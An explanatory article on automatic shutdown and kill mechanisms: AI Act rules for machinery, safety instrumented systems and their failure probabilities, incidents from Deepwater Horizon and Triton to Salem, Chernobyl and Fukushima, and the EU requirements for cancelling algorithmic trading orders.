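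In an August 2026 article in Social Europe, trade unionists from ETUC fear that the Commission will dilute the AI Act's safeguards when it transfers them, and they call the wait until August 2028 a "two-year limbo". They imagine a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, and no record shows what went wrong.

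The complaint about timing is weaker than it sounds, because the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products had not yet begun to apply, and the Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for toys and medical devices as well. Machinery will fall behind only if the Commission misses its deadline. In that case, other products will have binding AI requirements on 2 August 2028 and machinery will not. Under the old arrangement, the requirements would have applied to machinery without any further act.

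The unions' argument about standards is stronger. A standard can show a manufacturer how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. Annex III currently has no rule on the quality of training data, for example, so a manufacturer who ignores a standard on that subject breaks no specific rule. The list of provisions that the Commission must carry over also omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to tell workers before using high-risk AI at the workplace.

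ETUC also worries that legislators may further narrow the definition of a "safety component", leaving systems such as the forklift's brake outside the high-risk category. Under the Omnibus, the brake would still count as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. But AI in a machine is high-risk only if the product also belongs to a category for which the machinery regulation provides outside assessment. A person-detecting device sold separately belongs to such a category. A system built into the forklift may belong to one only if its behaviour is "self-evolving", and the British department expects relatively few machines to qualify at present. If "self-evolving" excludes models frozen after training, the brake could fall outside the high-risk rules even if the definition of a safety component stays the same.

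## How do chemical plants and oil rigs shut down automatically?

Chemical plants and oil rigs rely on automatic shutdowns, called trips, because people can't see pressure rising inside a steel vessel and would often press a stop button too late. A safety instrumented system carries out these trips. It uses sensors, logic, and valves or switches to bring the plant to a safe state, and it is separate from the plant's normal controls.

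### One overpressure event

Suppose a vessel receives gas through an inlet valve and passes it on through an outlet valve. The normal control system adjusts the outlet valve to hold the pressure at 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure. Then the outlet valve sticks shut, and the pressure climbs by 0.1 bar every second.

When the pressure reaches 12 bar, an alarm sounds and the operator has 20 seconds to respond. If the pressure keeps rising, it reaches the trip limit of 14 bar. Three sensors used only by the safety system send their readings to a logic solver, a small dedicated computer. Once two of the three readings pass 14 bar, the logic solver cuts the current to an electrically held pilot valve. The pilot valve then releases the compressed air holding the inlet valve open, and a spring pushes the inlet valve shut.

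If the sensors and logic take one second and the inlet valve takes eight to close, the pressure peaks at no more than 14.9 bar, below the 16 bar at which a mechanical relief valve would open and vent the gas. A trip limit of 15.5 bar would be too late to keep the relief valve closed, while one of 10.5 bar might shut the plant down during ordinary fluctuations.

The inlet valve needs both current and air to stay open, so a cut cable or a burst air line also closes it. The same fail-safe principle applies to the conveyor cord that stops the belt when it snaps. The trip also latches, so the valve stays shut even when the pressure falls. The vessel still holds gas at nearly 15 bar, which a sound vessel can contain safely but which makes it dangerous for a mechanic to open.

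### Why the safety system is separate

Suppose the accident had instead started with the control system's own pressure sensor sticking at 9 bar. The controller would have closed the outlet valve to bring the pressure back up to 10 bar, and kept it closed while the real pressure went on rising. A trip that used the same sensor would also have received a reading of 9 bar and done nothing.

The 61508 Association (2017), a British industry group, lists this kind of shared failure first among its reasons for keeping control and safety systems separate. It also mentions systematic failures, which are mistakes in design or software that affect every copy of a device. The group wrote its guidance because suppliers increasingly sell control and safety as one product, and it wants plant owners to know what they may lose by buying them that way.

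Besides separate wiring, guidance on control systems from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recommends using different technologies, such as relief valves, along with independent utilities and independent maintenance and test procedures. Independent maintenance matters because a technician who calibrates all three sensors against the same faulty gauge makes all three inaccurate.

### From engineering standard to legal duty

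IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems in any industry. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants, and refinery engineers normally use this version to specify, install and test automatic shutdown systems. Neither standard is law, but broader legal duties give both legal weight.

OSHA's process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to US sites with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. Employers must document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", according to *OSHA Provides New Guidance on Good Engineering Practices* (2016), a note by the law firm Haynes Boone. They must also test the equipment as often as good practice and the manufacturer recommend, and more often if experience shows the need.

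OSHA (2000) said it would consider whether an employer met S84.01, the American standard for safety instrumented systems, but declined to treat the standard as the only acceptable practice. In a later letter, quoted in *OSHA Endorses ISA-84 Standards for Use in Process Safety Management*, the agency accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as good practice. OSHA's *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2016) notes that such letters explain existing duties and cannot create new ones.

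An employer can nevertheless be cited over a voluntary standard. In April 2004 an explosion at a Formosa Plastics plant in Illinois killed five workers. Control Global's *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs* reports that OSHA cited the company for, among other things, not documenting that its older control equipment complied with good practice "such as" S84.01. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method is good practice, which is usually harder than following the standard.

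The European Union's Seveso III Directive covers sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. Operators must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, and those with the largest quantities must submit a safety report to the authorities. The directive leaves the design of automatic shutdown systems to the operators. Britain kept its version of these rules after leaving the Union. According to HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, British inspectors compare the measures in a safety report with IEC 61511 or an equivalent, which may be a company's own standard. The report must link each safety system directly to the hazard it protects against.

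### Integrity levels and the proof test

IEC 61511 assigns a rarely used trip one of four safety integrity levels based on its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it will not work when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Failures when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
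| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

Most of this probability comes from hidden faults, such as a shutdown valve that has rusted in the open position, just as an emergency stop button that nobody presses can fail unnoticed. Engineers look for these faults with periodic proof tests.

For a single channel, meaning one sensor, one logic solver and one valve, the approximate formula is:

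average probability of failure on demand = dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

We divide by two because a hidden fault can appear at any time between tests, so on average it lasts half the interval.

Suppose the channel suffers 2 dangerous undetected failures per million hours and is proof-tested every year (8,760 hours). The chance of a hidden fault developing during the year is 0.000002 × 8,760, or about 0.0175. Half of that is 0.0088, which puts the channel just within level 2.

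*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains that the result can also be read as a share of time. In the long run, this channel is out of action 0.88 percent of the time, or about 77 hours a year, without anyone knowing. Those hours are very unevenly spread. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component tested yearly would go about 56 years before its first such failure. With 25 of these components, a test would find a failure roughly every second year.

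A manager at a small plant could therefore spend a whole career without seeing a proof test find a fault, and might reasonably wonder whether the plant needs so many tests. Testing every two years would double the probability to 0.0175 and drop the channel to level 1, with no visible change in the plant.

The formula also holds only if the proof test finds every hidden fault. If the test finds only 90 percent of them and the rest remain until an overhaul after ten years, the faults it can find contribute 0.0079 to the chance of failure. The other 10 percent contribute 0.0088, because they last ten times as long. The total is about 0.017, which is nearly double the chance of failure with a perfect test and again puts the channel in level 1.

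### What a second channel adds

Now suppose the plant has two such channels, and either can shut off the gas alone. If their failures were entirely unrelated, the average chance of finding both out of action would be about 0.0001. (It is 0.0175 squared, divided by three. The divisor is three because the chance of a double fault grows with the square of the time since the last test.)

If 5 percent of the dangerous failures are instead common-cause failures, the unrelated failures contribute (0.95 × 0.0175)² ÷ 3, or about 0.00009. The common-cause failures contribute 0.05 × 0.0175 ÷ 2, or about 0.00044. The total is roughly 0.0005, which is level 3, and over four fifths of it comes from the common-cause failures.

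This affects where the owner should spend money. On the same simple model, a third channel would only reduce the total from 0.00053 to 0.00044, because a shared cause would disable that channel as well. Reducing the common-cause share from 5 to 2 percent, perhaps by using a different make of valve in one channel, would reduce the total to about 0.00027 without a third channel. The model is crude, since some causes will disable two channels and leave another working. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes a Norwegian method for oil and gas installations that corrects for this with a factor that depends on how the channels are arranged.

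The 5 percent is usually a judgement, because few plants have enough double failures to measure it. It is therefore the least certain number in the calculation, though it determines the largest part of the result.

### Two out of three

Adding channels also creates more chances for false alarms. If either of two channels can shut down the plant, a fault in either can shut it down unnecessarily. The lost production is expensive, and people can make mistakes during the restart, when much of the plant is away from its normal condition.

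The owner could require both channels to agree before the plant shuts down, but then a hidden fault in either one would block a real shutdown. Under two-out-of-three voting, any two of three channels can trigger a shutdown, so a single faulty channel can neither cause a false shutdown nor block a real one.

The table below continues the example under three assumptions: each channel gives a false alarm once every 20 years, technicians repair it within a day, and 5 percent of false alarms also have a shared cause. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives a general failure formula for such arrangements.

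| Arrangement | Average probability of missing a real demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | one in 20 years |
| Two channels, either suffices | 0.0005 | one in about 10 years |
| Two channels, both must agree | 0.017 | one in about 400 years |
| Three channels, any two suffice | 0.0007 | one in about 400 years |

Two-out-of-three voting causes far fewer unnecessary shutdowns than a two-channel system in which either channel can trigger one, but it fails slightly more often when a shutdown is needed, and it requires a third channel. It also lets technicians take one channel out for testing while the other two keep protecting the plant.

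The table assumes three complete channels, but many plants vote only among the sensors. Suppose that, of the 2 failures per million hours in a single channel, the sensor accounts for 0.5, the logic for 0.1 and the valve for 1.4. Replacing the one sensor with three voting sensors then reduces the probability of failure only from 0.0088 to about 0.0067, because the single valve may still be stuck. A second shutdown valve in the same pipe would reduce it much more.

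### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17. The last barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of sealing devices on the seabed. One of them, the blind shear ram, had blades that could cut the drillpipe and seal the well.

The crew could operate the preventer with push buttons. An automatic backup, the deadman system, was supposed to close the blind shear ram if the preventer lost electrical power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig. Unlike the gas valve above, the ram needed energy to close. It depended on batteries and stored hydraulic fluid, and if these failed, the well stayed open. There is probably a good reason for this design, since closing the ram by mistake would cut the drillpipe. But somebody has to know whether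 the batteries are charged, and nobody on this rig had a way to check.

The deadman system had two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, and either could close the ram. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, found in *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) that faulty wiring in the blue pod had drained a critical battery before the day of the accident. In the yellow pod, a key valve had two coils that were meant to pull together, but another wiring mistake made them pull against each other, which would normally have kept the valve shut. However, one of the yellow pod's batteries was probably flat too, which disabled one coil and let the other open the valve.

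So the ram probably did start to close that night, but the drillpipe had buckled and part of it lay outside the blades. The ram punctured the pipe without sealing the well. A few minutes earlier, the crew had stopped the flow by closing another ram around the pipe. If the CSB is right, the automatic stop restarted that flow by puncturing the pipe. The CSB calls this the most likely sequence but says it cannot rule out every other account.

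Failure rates for batteries and valves would not have predicted this failure. The calculation covers parts that fail at random, but here the ram met a pipe in a position it could not cut. The board also found that the ram could not reliably cut the thicker pipe used for all the rig's earlier drilling at the site. Norway's industry guideline requires at least level 2 for a blowout preventer's ability to seal around a pipe or close an open hole, but it sets no level for cutting a pipe and then sealing the well. The guideline's figures also cover only what happens after someone presses the button, so they leave out the chance that nobody presses it.

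### Tests that a broken system can pass

Testing could have revealed the wiring faults. The rig's weekly tests covered the parts the crew used daily. The crew could satisfy the rules by closing the blind shear ram with a low-pressure circuit, but the deadman system used a high-pressure circuit that contained the miswired valve. At the time, neither US regulations nor the industry's recommended practice required any test of the deadman system.

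A test of the whole system might have missed the faults anyway. Either pod could close the ram on its own, so the crew would have seen the test succeed whether one pod worked or both did. With the figures from the earlier example, a dead channel raises the probability of failure from 0.0005 to 0.0088, but the system still passes the test. The CSB warned in 2014 that the industry's newer test procedure had this weakness.

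Testing parts individually can miss faults that appear only when the parts work together. The miswired valve opened when technicians energised either coil alone, but the deadman system was designed to energise both, and then the valve generally stayed shut. The manufacturer's factory procedure would have caught the problems because it ran the complete sequence separately through each of the four electronic modules, two in each pod, and cut the power and hydraulic pressure in both orders.

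The board had seen a similar mistake in the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. A high-level alarm failed to sound, although technicians tested it every six months. They usually pushed its float up with a metal rod, which hid a defect in the float. The manufacturer's method was to raise the liquid and see whether the float rose with it.

### Triton, 2017

In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant, which TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks* places in Saudi Arabia. The malware could let them stop the controllers from shutting the plant down in an emergency. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, it was also meant to make everything appear normal.

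No disaster followed, because the Triton malware had bugs. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into its safe state, and that investigators discovered the attack while examining the shutdown. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute. A US indictment charges one of the institute's employees and describes two emergency shutdowns, but prosecutors have yet to prove these allegations in court.

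The shutdowns were spurious trips, but they were also the only warning the plant got. If the malware caused both, the earlier shutdown doesn't seem to have led anyone to discover it, because the attackers were still able to act in August. A plant that treats every spurious trip as a nuisance and restarts quickly may lose evidence of an attack.

Fail-safe design helped, since a disturbance inside the controllers led to a shutdown. But the attackers' mistakes caused that disturbance, and better attack software might have left the plant running with no working protection. The failure calculation does not help here, because an attacker can choose to disable every channel at once. Voting among three identical controllers would therefore add very little protection.

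Separation therefore has to protect safety systems from people as well as from faults. The FBI recommends isolated networks for safety systems, one-way gateways for any data they send out, and locked cabinets for the controllers. It also advises plants to audit the physical keys that permit reprogramming and to sound an alarm whenever a controller is in programming mode. These measures make maintenance less convenient, and convenience is part of the appeal of products that integrate control and safety.

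### Standards in 2025 and 2026

IEC 61511 has not had a new edition since these events. The set that the IEC (2026) issued in February still contains the 2016 edition of the main part, with a 2017 amendment. That edition already requires a security risk assessment of the safety system. In September 2025, the equipment users' association EEMUA (2025) published a second edition of its guide to applying the standard.

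IEC 61508 is being revised. The current edition dates from 2010, and voting on the draft of the new software part closed in May 2025 (IEC, 2025). The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to the consultancy Gofore (2025), it will clarify how to treat dormant faults in diagnostics, the circuits and software meant to detect other faults.

The draft also clarifies how the standard applies to human factors, security and artificial intelligence. Engineers will have to consider deliberate attacks when they analyse hazards and risks, but the IEC refers them to a separate series of standards, IEC 62443, for the defences.

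## What does a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown achieve, and what does it leave running?

Like chemical plants, nuclear reactors have automatic trips, which engineers call scrams. A scram ends the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing enough heat to melt itself if it isn't cooled.

### From a measured limit to falling rods

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more atoms, and the power stays steady when each split leads on average to exactly one more. Engineers call any departure from this balance reactivity. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Control rods absorb neutrons, which lowers reactivity.

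In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, a scram goes like this:

1. Several sensors measure, for example, the water level in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor makes steam for the turbine. If enough of them show that the level is too low, the protection system sends a trip signal.
2. The signal cuts the current to a coil in each of two circuit breakers, which releases a latch and opens the breaker.
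3. Either breaker, by opening, cuts the power to the electromagnets that hold up the control rods.
4. The rods fall into the core under their own weight, usually in two or three seconds.
5. The chain reaction dies out. Its power drops to a few percent almost at once and fades over the next few minutes, because some atomic fragments release their neutrons late.

In a boiling water reactor the rods enter from below, so water under pressure has to push them in. Operators of either type of reactor can also start a scram by hand from the control room.

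### What the American design criteria require

The federal rules for this equipment are in the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix A). Criteria 20 to 29 cover the protection system, which detects trouble and triggers the scram, and the equipment that controls reactivity.

Criterion 20 requires the protection system to act automatically, and early enough to prevent fuel damage in events that a plant should expect during its life, such as the loss of a pump. Under criterion 21, no single failure may disable the protection, and staff must be able to test the channels independently while the reactor is running. Without such tests, a working channel can hide a dead one, as happened with the blowout preventer on Deepwater Horizon.

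To prevent common-cause failure, Criterion 22 requires that an earthquake or a maintenance job not disable all the channels together, and that designers use different kinds of equipment as far as is practical. If the system loses power, is disconnected or is exposed to conditions such as fire, steam or flooding, Criterion 23 requires it to fail into a safe state or another state that the designer can show is acceptable.

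Criterion 24 requires protection systems to be separate from control systems, though it does not ban shared parts. For example, one sensor might serve both the control system and one of three protection channels, where any two channels can trigger a scram. If that sensor fails, it may both upset the reactor and disable its protection channel. A scram would then need both remaining channels, so one more failure would block it. The criterion requires the remaining channels to meet the full standard, including surviving another single failure, so a designer who shares sensors will often need a fourth channel.

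The second way of shutting down comes from criterion 26, which requires two independent systems based on different principles. One must use control rods, and the other usually adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water. The second system only has to handle planned changes in power, so it can be much too slow to replace a failed scram.

Under Criterion 25, a single malfunction of the control system, such as an accidental withdrawal of rods, must not damage the fuel. Criterion 27 requires the core to stay coolable in an accident even if a rod sticks, and Criterion 28 requires designers to limit how far and how fast reactivity can rise. Criterion 29 requires an "extremely high probability" that the systems will work in expected events, but doesn't give a number.

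### Salem, 1983

The Salem plant in New Jersey had the first real failure of an automatic scram in the commercial fleet, according to What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*. On 25 February 1983, its Unit 1 reactor was at 12 percent power when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators scrammed the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later.

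The automatic scram had also failed three days earlier, but no one noticed. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1983), a supervisor ordered a manual scram at about the moment the automatic signal arrived, and the manual scram took effect 3.6 seconds after that signal. Plant staff checked the order of events on the computer printout but not the intervals between them, so they concluded that the automatic scram had worked. They restarted the reactor the next day.

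Each breaker had two release mechanisms. The undervoltage trip opened the breaker when its coil lost current, and the shunt trip opened it when its coil received current. An automatic signal used only the undervoltage trip, while a manual signal used both. The undervoltage trip was fail-safe because a power cut would also set it off, but friction had jammed its latch. On both days, the shunt trip, which needs electricity to work, opened the breakers.

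In 1974 Westinghouse, which made the breakers, recommended lubricating them after one malfunctioned at another plant. Salem's owner said it had never known of this advice. Nobody did preventive maintenance on the breakers from their installation in 1976 until January 1983, and the Westinghouse representative who helped with the work that month didn't know of the advice either. Breakers at the neighbouring Unit 2 had already failed to open in August 1982 and January 1983. The NRC proposed a fine of $850,000.

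An earlier federal study had estimated that a scram would fail about 3.6 times in 100,000 attempts. At ten attempts a year, a single reactor would have one failure in about 2,800 years, but Salem had two in three days. The two breakers were of the same type and had missed the same maintenance, so their failures were not independent. An industry-wide average is also a poor guide to the risk at a badly maintained plant, and the NRC acknowledged that the true failure rate might vary more between plants than its studies implied.

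The failures did no harm at low power. At full power, if the steam generators had lost their whole main water supply, a manual scram within 30 seconds would still have prevented serious heating. The NRC calculated that a scram after about a minute and a half would have done little to limit the peak pressure, which could reach about 3,650 pounds per square inch and might deform valves needed for emergency cooling. Stopping the turbine after 30 seconds would have cut the peak to about 2,700 pounds per square inch even without a scram, because the turbine would no longer draw steam from generators that were boiling dry.

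### The rule on failed scrams

The NRC issued its rule on failed scrams, 10 CFR 50.62, in June 1984. Regulators and industry had argued over the problem since around 1970, and a new draft was about 95 percent complete when the breakers stuck at Salem, which made the rule more urgent.

Under eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, every pressurised water reactor must have equipment that automatically stops the turbine and starts the backup water supply to the steam generators when a scram seems to have failed. This equipment must be independent of the reactor trip system and of a different kind. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second, different scram system, but the rule does not require one for Westinghouse reactors such as Salem's.

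Boiling water reactors need an alternative way to insert the rods, a system to inject a boron solution, and an automatic shutoff for the pumps that circulate water through the core. Slower circulation lets more steam form, which lowers the reactor's power.

After the failure at Salem, one reviewer, W. Kerr, asked at a meeting recorded by the NRC how a second scram system would address a failure caused by poor maintenance and poor management. It was a good question, because a plant that neglects one system may well neglect a second. Other measures, listed in NRC's *Issue 75*, dealt with the cause more directly. Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants had to make the automatic signal operate the shunt trip as well. All plants had to test their different trip mechanisms independently with the reactor running, and to analyse every unscheduled shutdown before restarting. Raughley and Lanik, who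 later reviewed the rule for the NRC, concluded that it had reduced the risk.

### Chernobyl, 1986

Pressing a button made the stop work at Salem, but at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, it probably made matters worse. On 26 April 1986, operators of the Unit 4 reactor were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power some of the cooling pumps. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, they pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40. Three seconds later, alarms showed the power rising sharply.

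*The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains how the control rods could have caused this. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was raised, the graphite kept water, which absorbs more neutrons, out of the space the absorbing part had left. This gave the rod more effect in normal use. But when a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained in the channel below the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out, and reactivity at the bottom of the core rose before the absorbing part could reach it.

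A rod needed 18 seconds to insert fully into the 7-metre-high core, an average of about 0.4 metres per second. In the three seconds between the button press and the alarms, the rods would have moved roughly 1.2 metres, about the length of the water column.

This effect was dangerous because the operators had raised almost all the rods, and the upper and lower halves of the core were behaving nearly like two separate reactors. Steam also raised the power in this design, so extra heat at the bottom produced more steam, which produced more heat.

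INSAG-7 calls the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" but leaves open what started the power surge, because the slowing pumps were probably adding reactivity too. An automatic trip would have inserted the same rods. The operators had blocked a trip that would have acted when the turbine stopped, and the advisory group's first report, in 1986, said that this trip would have saved the reactor. INSAG-7 withdrew that claim and said the trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner.

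Staff at another Soviet plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had discovered the effect in 1983. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and promised design changes, but made none. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

The accident also shows why separating protection from control can be difficult. The rods at Chernobyl regulated the power, evened it out across the core and shut the reactor down in an emergency. The operators raised nearly all of them to keep the reactor running, which left them too far out to stop it quickly. The IAEA group criticised the design for allowing these purposes to conflict, but also faulted the operators for changing the test on the spot. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, rejected much of this in Nuclear Engineering International. He argued that staff could not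 avoid some of the conditions the group criticised, and that a reactor that could explode under them should not have been operating.

Soviet engineers then replaced the rods with a design that left no water column at the bottom and cut the insertion time from 18 to 12 seconds. They also told the advisory group that they had equipped each reactor with 24 fast rods that could sharply reduce reactivity in under 2.5 seconds.

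### Fukushima, 2011, and the heat that remains

When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the scram at Fukushima Daiichi automatically inserted the control rods in Units 1 to 3, according to *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator. The site lost outside power, but diesel generators started and cooling continued. Staff expected to bring the reactors to cold shutdown by following the normal procedures, according to *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, an official inquiry report on the website of Japan's Cabinet Secretariat. Then the tsunami flooded the generators and much of the electrical equipment.

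The danger came from decay heat. The fragments of split atoms are radioactive and release heat as they decay. Control rods absorb neutrons, so they can stop atoms from splitting, but they have no effect on this decay. The Way-Wigner approximation, named after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, estimates the remaining heat:

decay heat = 0.0622 × P × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P is the reactor's thermal power before the scram, t is the time since the scram and T is how long the reactor had been running, with both times in seconds. For a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts that has run for a year, or about 31.6 million seconds, the first term in the brackets is 0.194 one hour after the scram and the second is 0.032. Multiplying the difference, 0.163, by 0.0622 and by 3,000 gives about 30 megawatts.

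| Time after the scram | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water it can boil away per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.7 percent | 112 MW | 180 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 1.0 percent | 30 MW | 48 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.4 percent | 13 MW | 21 tonnes |
| 1 week | 0.2 percent | 7 MW | 11 tonnes |
| 30 days | 0.1 percent | 4 MW | 6 tonnes |

The last column assumes the water is already at boiling point at ordinary air pressure. Over the first day, the heat would boil away about 690 tonnes of it. The approximation is rough, but even with a sizeable error, somebody would still have to keep supplying water or remove the heat by other means.

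The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes after the scram. Unit 3, which had a thermal power of roughly 2,400 megawatts, was still producing around 25 megawatts of heat. The Government of Japan reported that the unit's flooded seawater pumps could no longer transfer this heat to the sea. Batteries kept some of its equipment running longer than at the other units, and a pump driven by the reactor's own steam ran with interruptions until late the next morning. The fuel eventually melted in all three reactors that had been running.

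### When has a reactor stopped being dangerous?

A scram stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat. The hazard ends only when the plant can keep the fuel cool for as long as that heat continues. TEPCO's *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* describes the goal as a stable cold shutdown, with the water in the reactor below 100°C. A reactor in cold shutdown still needs continued heat removal.

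A power cut can stop a reactor's chain reaction and also disable its cooling. Designers can make a loss of power trigger the emergency shutdown, or scram, because gravity can pull the control rods into the core within a few seconds. But the fuel keeps producing heat, and removing it takes months and usually requires pumps, valves and electricity.

Unit 1 at Fukushima had a cooling system that could work without pumps, by letting steam condense in a tank above the reactor. To make the system fail-safe against a leak, its valves were designed to close if their control circuits lost power, since a loss of power might mean that a pipe had broken. The plant had no leak when the tsunami cut the power, but the valves probably closed, or nearly closed, and the reactor lost the cooling it needed.

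American law requires heat removal separately from shutdown. Criterion 34 of the general design criteria requires a system to remove residual heat, and that system must work on either the plant's own power or an outside supply, even after a single failure. A tsunami that floods generators and switchgear together is a common-cause failure, well beyond the single failure the criterion covers.

### Counting unneeded scrams

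A needless scram costs money and makes the plant less safe, because the plant then depends on its systems for removing decay heat. It is also another chance for the scram itself to fail.

The NRC therefore tracks unplanned scrams, both automatic and manual, at every American power reactor. It converts the number in the last four quarters to a rate per 7,000 hours of operation, a little under a year. A reactor with two scrams in 8,000 hours has a rate of 1.75. Four in the same period would give a rate of 3.5, and any rate above 3 brings closer inspection. The NRC separately counts scrams with complications, such as the loss of the normal water supply for cooling the reactor afterwards.

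Counting manual scrams may make operators hesitate to press the button, because they know each one counts against the plant. But if only automatic scrams counted, a plant could improve its record by having operators scram the reactor just before the automatic system did. The rate also doesn't measure whether the protection works, since Salem's first failure would have counted as one ordinary scram.

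In 1983 the NRC assumed that each reactor would need to scram about ten times a year. American reactors now average fewer than one unplanned scram a year. If the chance of a scram failing had stayed the same, this drop alone would have made failed scrams about ten times rarer. Since plants can't relax the trip limits very far, most of the reduction in scrams has to come from pumps, valves and control systems that break down less often.

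## How must a trading firm be able to cut off its own algorithms?

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least one detail of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. A firm might use one to spread a large sale over a day, or to quote prices to other traders and update them many times a second.

An order sent to an exchange usually stays there until someone trades against it or the firm cancels it. A firm that shuts down a faulty program may therefore leave thousands of live orders on the exchange with nothing managing them. European law requires firms to be able to cancel their orders as well as shut down the program.

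### The power to cancel

Article 17 of MiFID II, the European Union's main directive on securities markets, requires firms that use algorithms to have effective risk controls and to prevent their systems from sending erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market. The details are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6. Britain kept this regulation after leaving the Union, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes it.

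Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a trading firm to have kill functionality. As an emergency measure, the firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients.

The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) explains that withdrawing orders can't be effective otherwise. If a firm runs 40 algorithms and can't tell their orders apart, it must either cancel everything or leave the faulty orders in the market.

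The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, decided in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm does not need a single button covering every kind of asset. A firm with several trading systems may combine switches and procedures, provided that a single decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset of them. A firm could presumably have five switches on five systems, but if someone has to telephone five desks, the calls are part of the stopping time. ESMA did not define "immediately" in seconds. It also recommended gradual procedures where one button controls everything, because withdrawing a large firm's orders all at once can disturb a market.

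A trading firm can restrict its kill functionality to a few people, whereas anyone within reach of a conveyor may press its emergency stop. The firm's compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill functionality or be in contact at all times with someone who does. The firm must also have a policy on when to use it.

### What cancelling leaves behind

Article 12 covers only existing orders, so a faulty program that keeps running can send new ones. Article 14 therefore also requires the firm to be able to shut down the algorithm or trading system without creating disorderly trading conditions.

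Cancelling also can't undo trades. Suppose an algorithm is meant to buy 1,000 shares at €20, but a fault makes it send 50 orders for 1,000 shares each. By the time someone cancels them, 18 orders have traded in full, one has traded for 400 shares, and 31 haven't traded at all.

| | Shares | Value at €20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 50,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Cancelled in time | 31,600 | €632,000 |
| Already bought | 18,400 | €368,000 |

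The firm wanted only 1,000 shares, so it has 17,400 too many. Its own buying has probably pushed the price up, and selling will push it down again. If the firm sells the surplus at an average of €19.50, it loses €8,700. It could wait for a better price, but the price might fall further. If the orders were trading at 200 shares a second, cancelling a minute later would have left the firm with another 12,000 shares.

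Someone still has to deal with these positions after the stop has worked, so Article 14 requires firms to have alternative arrangements for managing their outstanding orders and positions.

Cancelling every order can also lose the firm money. Suppose another of its algorithms has correctly bought €5 million of shares and has an order waiting to sell futures, to protect the firm if prices fall. Cancelling that order too would remove the protection. Article 12 requires the firm to be able to identify which algorithm sent each order, so it can cancel only the faulty algorithm's orders for 31,600 shares and keep the futures order.

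### The controls around the switch

A person who takes a minute to notice a problem is too slow to stop an algorithm that sends hundreds of orders a second, so much of RTS 6 deals with automatic controls.

The system must check each order's price, value and size against limits before the order leaves the firm, and it must cap the number of messages sent to the exchange. The firm must also count how many times a strategy repeats. After a set number of repetitions, the system must disable itself, like a latching trip, until a designated member of staff re-enables it. In the example above, a limit of three repetitions would have stopped the algorithm at 3,000 shares.

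RTS 6 allows a trader to override the limits for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, but the risk management function must verify the override and a designated person must authorise it.

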